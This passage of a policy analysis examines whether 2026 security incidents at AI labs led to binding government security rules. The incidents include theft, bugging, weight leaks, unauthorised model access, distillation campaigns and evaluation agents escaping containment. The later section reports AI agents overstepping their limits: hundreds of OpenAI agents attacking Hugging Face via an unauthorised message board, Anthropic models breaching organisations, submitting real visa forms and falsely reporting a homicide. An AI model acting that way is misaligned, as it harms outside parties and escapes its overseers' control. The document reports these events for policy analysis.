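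The government's need to prove that the victim guarded its secrets reasonably well also affects what a prosecution reveals. The indictment therefore includes seven paragraphs on Google's guards, cameras, access controls and training. The defence has an interest in showing that the security was weak, but it represents a man accused of theft. Nobody in the courtroom has the job of judging whether a frontier lab's security is good enough for the public. A regulator or an independent investigator could do that, but the criminal case did not require either one.

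Officials and the public learned in detail from Ding's prosecution how he had beaten Google's controls, an advantage over the silence that followed OpenAI's forum breach. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, eight days after Google found the old uploads. But the case depended on Google's cooperation. A company that expected penalties for its own lapses might be slower to call the FBI unless the law also required it to report.

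### Sanctions on the companies around Ding

The government took one step beyond prosecution when, on 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up programme that had accepted Zhisuan) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreign parties that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets.

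Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified measures in return. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Ding transferred a 7% stake to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus in exchange for investment.

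These sanctions are binding and name the case, but they restrict the companies accused of benefiting from the theft, and Americans who might do business with them. They require nothing of Google or any other AI developer, so they are not a security mandate. Their practical effect may be small, at least for Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct.

### The recording device at OpenAI

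OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Company leaders used the room for confidential meetings and briefings with government officials. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan installed a hidden audio recording device at OpenAI. He is a Saudi national and permanent US resident who had worked there since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and a court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had fired him and referred the matter to the FBI.

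*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the complaint, which is circumstantial but fairly detailed. About six weeks before staff found the device, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held high-level meetings and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked for help building a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. Prosecutors have not charged her. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the conference room on ten days that month, though only executives and their assistants could reserve it.

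No camera covered the room itself when the device was placed there. OpenAI and the FBI installed one after the device was discovered, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recording board of the same make in a bag that held his wallet and identity card. According to the complaint, he and two family members had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

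Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, has said that the allegations are "wholly out of character", that his client had booked the flight in advance and that people should not draw conclusions from his nationality. Pernik also stressed that the government charged Alfozan under a recording statute and not as a foreign agent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. The only count is indeed under the federal Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years, as Gioino reports. The Act covers attempted as well as successful interceptions of a conversation. The charge is also easier to bring than the espionage counts that caused trouble in Ding's case, because prosecutors need not prove that Alfozan meant to help any government.

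It is not known whether the device recorded anything. OpenAI's investigators could not recover or decrypt any files from its memory card. The company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and its statement does not rule out that the device recorded and transmitted a conversation. Still, nothing public suggests a loss on the scale of Ding's, let alone a theft of weights.

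The Los Angeles Times found the board allegedly used on sale for $24, while a lab at level 3 of the RAND security scale should be able to resist disloyal insiders with up to $1 million. One device doesn't establish OpenAI's level, particularly since staff found it within about two days. But access controls on servers would not have stopped it, so a rule addressing this method would also have to cover physical security, for instance by requiring sweeps for hidden devices or tighter control of who can enter.

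Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the arrest showed why winning the race to superintelligence was "a national security prerogative" and why the President was right to create the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, promised to find and prosecute people who try to steal the technology.

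None of the three proposed a duty for AI companies in those statements. The Los Angeles Times noted that the administration was rejecting calls to regulate AI at the time, arguing that regulation would hamper growth and competition. This fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's prediction, because senior officials already described AI as a matter of national security, yet they answered an alleged insider threat at the leading American lab with an arrest. He could reply that the technology is not yet frightening enough and that the breach was small.

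### The four tests

The order test in Ding's case starts no later than early January 2024, when the FBI was already searching his home. The indictments, conviction and sanctions all came later, so they pass. They also pass the attribution test because they name him or his company. They fall short on fit because his case exposed weak monitoring of an employee who was entitled to see the documents, and none of these measures requires better monitoring at Google or anywhere else.

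The prosecution and the sanctions resulted from the theft, but the powers behind them are older. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996. The President signed the sanctions law in January 2023, almost a year before Google discovered what Ding had done, and the State Department first used it in February 2026 in an unrelated case, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). None of these measures is a security mandate, so the verdict is "no link".

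The response in the first days after the arrest in the Alfozan case leads to the same verdict. The prosecution and the officials' statements followed the discovery and name the episode, but they impose no duty on OpenAI or its rivals, so there is no mandate to test for fit or independence. A later bill on insider threats could cite the device and meet the tests for order, attribution and perhaps fit. To meet the independence test, its sponsors would still have to show that they were not using a well-publicised arrest to advance a rule they already wanted.

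## Stolen or leaked weights, unauthorised access and copying through outputs

Ding took no model weights, and nobody has shown that Alfozan did, but other people have obtained weights since 2023. In 2026, a group of outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model for two weeks before the public heard about it, and American officials accused Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models by sending the models millions of requests. These cases are closer to the theft in *AI 2027* than stolen chip designs are, so they are a better test of whether losing a model leads a government to act.

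### Two leaks of weights that the developers had already shared

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights. Meta gave the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Nobody needed to break into Meta, because outside researchers already had the files. The leak became known at once because the download was public.

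On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate technology subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned that people could use LLaMA for fraud, spam, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed those risks before sharing the model, and what it had done since the leak to limit the harm. They objected to how permissively Meta had shared the model at least as much as to the leak.

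Six weeks later, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, and no law prevented this. A duty to guard weights makes little sense for a company that plans to give them away, and it would have been odd for officials to treat the leak as a grave loss when Meta was about to publish a better model.

The verdict for the LLaMA leak is "no link". The senators' letter mentioned the leak but did not require Meta to do anything. The reporting duty in the October 2023 executive order does not mention the leak, and it applied only to models trained with far more computing power than LLaMA.

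A smaller leak followed in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Other users suspected it came from the French company Mistral AI. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. According to Mensch, it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 and given to selected customers.

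Mensch had an obvious interest in playing down the leak, but if the model was built on Llama 2, much of it was already free to download. This case is also classed as "no link", because no government is known to have responded. The EU adopted its AI Act later in 2024, with a duty to secure the most capable models, but negotiators had settled the main terms in December 2023, before the leak, and the miqu model was very probably too small for that duty to apply.

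### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding exploitable software flaws. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model the same day, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people hunt for information about unreleased AI models.

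One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed where the model was located online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that the group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. So a breach at one supplier helped the group misuse its access through another, and a security duty that applied only to Anthropic's own servers might have covered neither.

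Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. The group still had access at that point. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming" unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence its core systems were affected. Its reference to a report suggests Anthropic may have learned of the problem from journalists, although the company did not say so.

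The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The article also claims that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

There is no sign that anyone copied the weights. The group could send requests to Mythos and read the answers, but the model stayed on computers the group did not control. Anthropic could therefore end the access by closing an account or moving the model.

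The episode was still embarrassing for a company that considered the model too dangerous to release. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the about 40 companies then testing Mythos. He also concluded that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. That is speculation, but the worry is reasonable, since the group needed only a contractor's access and a good guess.

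Coverage of the episode mentions an investigation by Anthropic but no official one. Two months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The dates alone might suggest a connection. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

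The order appears to have had a different cause, a safeguard bypass. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, citing Fortune, traces it to Amazon researchers who had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted methods of attack. The order also did little about the weakness exposed in April. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers kept their access to Mythos Preview, the version the Discord group had used. The order meets the test of timing but not those of attribution and fit, so it has no link to the April access.

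### The Fireworks breaches

In October 2026, criminals stole weights from Fireworks AI, a company that few people outside the industry had heard of and that is not a frontier lab. Fireworks rents out computing power and software for running AI models, mostly ones whose weights are free to download. It also lets companies such as Uber and Shopify train and run their own customised versions, according to a funding announcement (Fireworks, 2026).

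Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October, in which someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. In an updated notice on 9 November, the company said the intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" means passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Fireworks attributed the attack to a known group of cybercriminals.

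The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later, the intruder used the provider to reach those machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks did not say who was responsible.

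The company's notice lists model weights among the compromised material. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* specifies that the weights and datasets belonged to certain customers. Inc. Russia reports that the weights were taken in the second breach, while the "incomplete models" Claims Journal describes were taken in the first, so the intruders may have obtained models both times.

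The public record doesn't show whose models the thieves took or how good those models were. Fireworks' business is based on open models, so the thieves could probably have downloaded the underlying weights for free. They gained the results of the customer's own further training, which could be commercially valuable and could contain traces of private data. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that they took a frontier lab's unreleased model.

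The theft of credentials may have done more damage than the theft of the weights. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, had given Fireworks an access key. According to Inc. Russia, the intruder used that key to find more credentials, then used those to publish a malicious extension. Notion, which makes workplace software, said that the incident affected fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. On 2 November, more than a week after the second breach, Fireworks had first told Notion about an incident.

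Uber suffered the most publicly, because the intruders obtained drivers' names, addresses and licence numbers. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. Breach notices in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island alone list 7,870 people.

The drivers got formal notices under state data-breach laws, which do not cover weights. Fireworks says it notified law enforcement and the affected customers, but the legal duty apparent in this case concerned driving licences. Newer state AI laws cover incidents involving weights only at developers of the largest models, so they probably would not apply to a company like Fireworks.

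Fireworks described its breaches as part of a wave of what Google's security researchers call "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models. Greig reports that fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Most of these thieves want access they can resell. A stolen key serves that purpose as well as a copy of the weights would, and is much easier to take.

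No public record shows that the Fireworks breaches led to a new security duty for AI companies. The verdict is "no link", but it is early: Fireworks published the details only on 9 November 2026, and a legislator could still cite the case in a later bill. A law for frontier labs would still fit the case poorly, because the weak points were a hosting company's credentials and that company's own supplier.

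### Copying through outputs

In distillation, developers send a strong "teacher" model many questions, keep the useful answers, and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Written-out reasoning is especially helpful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

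Distillation is a standard technique that labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Reuters notes that it is legal and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. It isn't a breach in the ordinary sense, since the answers go to customers. The dispute is over who those customers are and what they agreed to. American labs forbid rivals to train on their outputs, and Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so a Chinese lab that wants its models' answers has to hide its identity. Labs can hinder this by checking customers more carefully, but not by protecting the weights better.

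OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It did not publish how many exchanges were involved. In a February 2026 memo, it told a House committee that DeepSeek was still doing so.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain how the accounts could pass for ordinary customers.

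VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. If those figures are right, DeepSeek, the best-known of the three labs, accounted for about 1% of the total. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

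Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched known researchers. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

The clearest US government response came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of "industrial-scale" distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government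 awareness".

The agencies say the companies avoid detection by sending requests through resellers that hide who the customer is, a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. They say software automatically switches to another route when a lab blocks one. They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, which is a stronger claim than Reuters' finding that distillation preserves selected skills in smaller models.

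China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. It promised countermeasures if Washington used them as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating. They said they were open to acting where copying amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters.

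The September document recommended defences to American labs but gave them no orders. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) points out that, as of mid-October, the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. In November, Washington said it would tighten China's access to advanced chips. That binds chip sellers, and Reuters did not describe it as a punishment for distillation.

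Anthropic changed its defences without waiting for a government rule. After reporting further copying in October, it stopped users from editing conversation records to draw out the model's reasoning, according to Zhou. Labs have a strong commercial reason to prevent copying, since each successful copy may become a cheaper competitor. Officials therefore have less need to mandate these defences than they would if the harm fell mainly on other people.

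The verdict for the September document is again "no link", because its recommendations are not legally binding and no security mandate followed. The document does well on the four tests, however. It came after the labs' disclosures, it is about the copying they described, its recommendations address the weakness, and it would probably not exist without the copying.

### Whether the predicted theft has happened

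By early December 2026, no company, court or government had publicly confirmed the theft of weights that a frontier lab was keeping to itself. The table compares the known cases with the theft in *AI 2027*.

| Case | Did someone copy the weights? | Whose model was it? | Who got the weights or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in *AI 2027* | Yes | The leading lab's secret model | The Chinese state |
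| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Meta's, already shared with researchers | Anyone who downloaded it |
| Mistral, 2024 | Yes | Mistral's, already shared with customers | Anyone who downloaded it |
| Mythos, 2026 | No sign of it | Anthropic's restricted model | A group on Discord |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Yes, according to the company's notice | Certain customers' | Criminals in the first breach; unknown in the second |
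| Distillation, 2024–2026 | No | Several American labs' models | Chinese companies, according to US agencies |

A defender of the scenarios can therefore fairly say that the triggering event has not happened yet. Each real case lacks at least one feature that makes the fictional theft alarming, and most lack several. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks involved models that many outsiders already had. The Discord group had a dangerous model but apparently did not want to do harm with it.

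But if, as this defence holds, only a theft on that scale counts, the record contains no evidence for the mechanism either, and the prediction rests on analogy and on guesses about how a president would behave. One would also expect milder cases to show a milder version of the mechanism. Distillation is probably the best case to check, because it involves China, the leading American labs and a loss that the security agencies call a threat to American technological leadership. The agencies responded by accusing the Chinese companies and advising the American labs.

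That comparison is suggestive at best. Stricter control of weights would not stop distillation, so distillation gave officials no reason to demand it. A theft of weights would directly implicate the lab's own security.

A second difficulty is that a theft may have happened without being publicly confirmed. Anthropic's statement about Mythos and OpenAI's long silence about the breach of its forum give little confidence that the public would hear promptly. But a secret theft would not be enough to prove the prediction right. Its defenders would also need to show that the government responded with binding security rules.

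Breaches may also prompt government action when no weights are stolen. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the administration was taking a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems.

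## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and Washington's response

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its AI agents had acted on live systems belonging to others, including the US government, during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software, such as a web browser. OpenAI had a much more serious containment failure in July, when its agents attacked another company.

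Axios called the White House's reaction a "reporting mandate" in its 9 October headline. If that is accurate, these failures led to a government mandate, which no theft from an AI company since 2023 has done.

### The lab as the source of the intrusion

When a thief copies a lab's secrets, the lab bears most of the commercial loss, so it has its own reason to improve its defences. It can also often keep the loss quiet, as OpenAI did with the forum breach. But a containment failure harms outsiders who had no say in how the lab ran its tests. Governments usually find it easier to justify rules against harming others than rules that make a company guard its own property.

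A victim that notices the intrusion can also go public without asking the lab, but many apparently did not notice. After the July attack, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

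Prosecution fits these break-ins less well than it fit the case of Linwei Ding. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. An AI agent can't stand trial, and an engineer who set up a faulty test presumably didn't intend a break-in. If anyone is held responsible for the damage, it will more likely be the company, through a regulator, a lawsuit or a new law.

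### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them. Two days later, OpenAI was still investigating what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

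METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

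If METR is right, nobody set out to harm Hugging Face, but a routine OpenAI evaluation still led hundreds of agents to attack the company. At least three safeguards failed: the agents reached outside systems, they reached one another, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own test.

A rule aimed at this weakness would require labs to isolate and monitor agents during internal tests. Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would come too late. With a reporting duty alone, officials would have learned sooner who was responsible, which is useful if the same agents are still running. But such duties usually start when a company discovers an incident, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report before 20 July, when the attack was already public.

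### Anthropic's incidents and the visa applications

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The first breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests.

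In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

The incidents that drew the sharpest official response did almost no damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

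In another incident, a Claude model falsely reported a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, so at least some had gone unnoticed for a month or more. Its public account did not name every agency involved.

Breaking into a company is very different from filling in a public web form, and a good reporting rule would probably reflect that. But both happened because a test that should have stayed inside the lab reached a live system. The cause can be as ordinary as a page failing to load, as it was in the visa case.

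### The Senate, the FTC and the gap in reporting

By early September, the federal government still had no public standard for reporting such incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the administration's framework for checking models before release lacked one, that the AI industry had no formal process of its own, and that existing state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. The framework, which grew out of a June executive order, was voluntary and did not define which models it covered. One person described the working definition to Axios as the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

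Congress first responded with an inquiry. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-signed the 2023 letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. The Senate can compel a company to hand over documents and send witnesses, but it can't use an inquiry to make OpenAI change how it isolates its agents. The inquiry may provide evidence for a law requiring such changes.

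On 24 September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyber attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would assess whether a company's own security was good enough, which was nobody's job in Ding's trial. The proposal is only a bill, and the board's findings would bind nobody unless a regulator or a court acted on them.

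The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more direct power. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The labs must answer the agency's questions, but the investigation doesn't yet require them to secure anything. It could end in an order like those the FTC has used to settle many cases about poor data security, which require a company to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it. Such an order against a lab would be a security mandate for that company only.

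However, the FTC's investigation is weak evidence that the Hugging Face attack prompted the government to act. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the attack may have widened the investigation or made it more urgent, but did not start it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now officially calls AI in general "super intelligence", a term that elsewhere means an AI far more capable than people. The Accord also applies to the companies' existing models.

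The signatories promised to adopt strong internal controls and set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech newspaper site iDNES.cz. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta added that company boards would review the auditors' reports themselves. He called the Accord "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did, according to Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026).

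Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) says the United States is staying with self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, but it had not done so by early December.

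A voluntary promise can have some legal effect because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. A lab that advertised outside audits and never held them might give the agency grounds to act. But the FTC would be enforcing consumer law against a misleading claim, and a company could avoid that by openly withdrawing from the Accord, which a mandate would prevent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

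Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the companies signed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune.

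The Force, a task force of officials and advisers, can coordinate agencies and recommend rules, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine a lab itself. Its members could still put pressure on a lab, because Ferguson's agency can sue companies and the department Michael works for buys AI from several labs.

#### The demand of October

Within days of its creation, the Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. It called this a critical national security responsibility and said it was not optional. It also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state police. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public.

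This is probably what Axios meant by a mandate, and officials spoke of it as one. They warned that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But RMF24 noted that the Force named no penalty for noncompliance. The published accounts also do not identify a law requiring immediate disclosure. Companies might comply anyway out of fear, especially those with government contracts to lose. That kind of pressure from a powerful customer is real, but it is hard to enforce evenly and easy for the next administration to drop.

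Anthropic had also already reported the incidents itself, so the Force was in effect telling the rest of the industry to do the same, but more quickly.

#### The charter and its deadline

The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. According to Hindustan Times, which cites media reports, the charter says the Force will study whether labs should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards to the government. Its report to Trump must also cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from overregulation.

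The Force has 120 days, though accounts differ on when they began. Stan says they began with the adoption of the charter, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) mentions only the Force's creation on 4 October, and 120 days from then would end on 1 February. The later date is better supported because Stan ties the start to a specific event. Either way, the Force had about two months left in early December.

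At the October meeting, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This description is broad enough to cover three or four of the five kinds of event in this inquiry, probably including a loss like the 2023 forum breach. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. According to a White House account that Bloomberg cited, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules.

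The next day, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the government, jointly published practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models. Hoefer notes that the practices were voluntary. Work on them probably began before the Force's demand, since three agencies are unlikely to have written them in the week that followed it.

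#### What Clayton and Kupor said

Clayton went further in an interview on 17 October. He said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" and was requiring labs to address any harm. He also said an agent's autonomy does not excuse the company that built it: "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk reports that he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. This is unusually good evidence of a link between the incident and a possible mandate, since the head of the body that may propose the rule cited the incident as a reason for it.

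He has also said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, citing the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. But banks talk candidly to the Federal Reserve partly because it can examine their books and punish them, and the Force has no equivalent power over AI labs.

Kupor focused on audits, saying in an interview on 12 October that independent auditors could report to a company's board while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. According to MeriTalk, he did not want the government simply to wait for companies to say they had done the work. He cited existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as the legal basis. Those laws can make a company pay after it has caused harm, but they are much less useful for deciding in advance how well a lab must isolate its agents, or for finding out about an escape that hurt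 nobody.

Democrats wanted protections that someone could enforce, and said a task force was no substitute for them. Speaking to CNN, Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting plan with the authority of Congress behind it. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Trahan's objection is more serious for labs and their victims, because recommendations to a president last only as long as a president wants them to. A defender of the Force could answer that 120 days is a reasonable time to design a reporting system, and that a hasty rule might flood officials with trivial reports. That answer is fair for a few months, but it would become less convincing if the deadline passed with nothing binding in place.

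### From warnings to incentives

Washington's tone softened in November. On the 4th, Michael said the Force would publish a list of all the laws and regulations that already apply to AI labs "in the next week or two". He hoped the list would give Americans confidence in the companies, and said the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. There was no public sign of the list by early December, and it would not impose new duties on the labs because it would cover only existing laws.

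Michael's remark suggests that an embarrassing failure may also lead officials to build a voluntary framework, partly to make legislation less likely. If that happened here, the containment failures led to a good deal of government activity and also strengthened the case inside the administration against a mandate.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and sets enforcement priorities. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminals, fraudsters and others who break the law. It also directs the task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum's instructions apply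 to prosecutors and would not require a lab that follows existing law to change anything.

The Super Intelligence Force met again on 12 November. Officials discussed a plan to limit some companies' legal liability after cyber incidents, but accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, reported that the Force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the relief is for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks.

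In Geller's account, the government would spare victims such as Hugging Face from legal trouble, while in Bloomberg's it might also spare the lab whose agents attacked them. CNA's report fits Geller's version better, since it describes ways to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to reveal attacks without fear of legal trouble. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed official describing a closed meeting. Both versions could be partly right if the relief covers any company that reports an incident.

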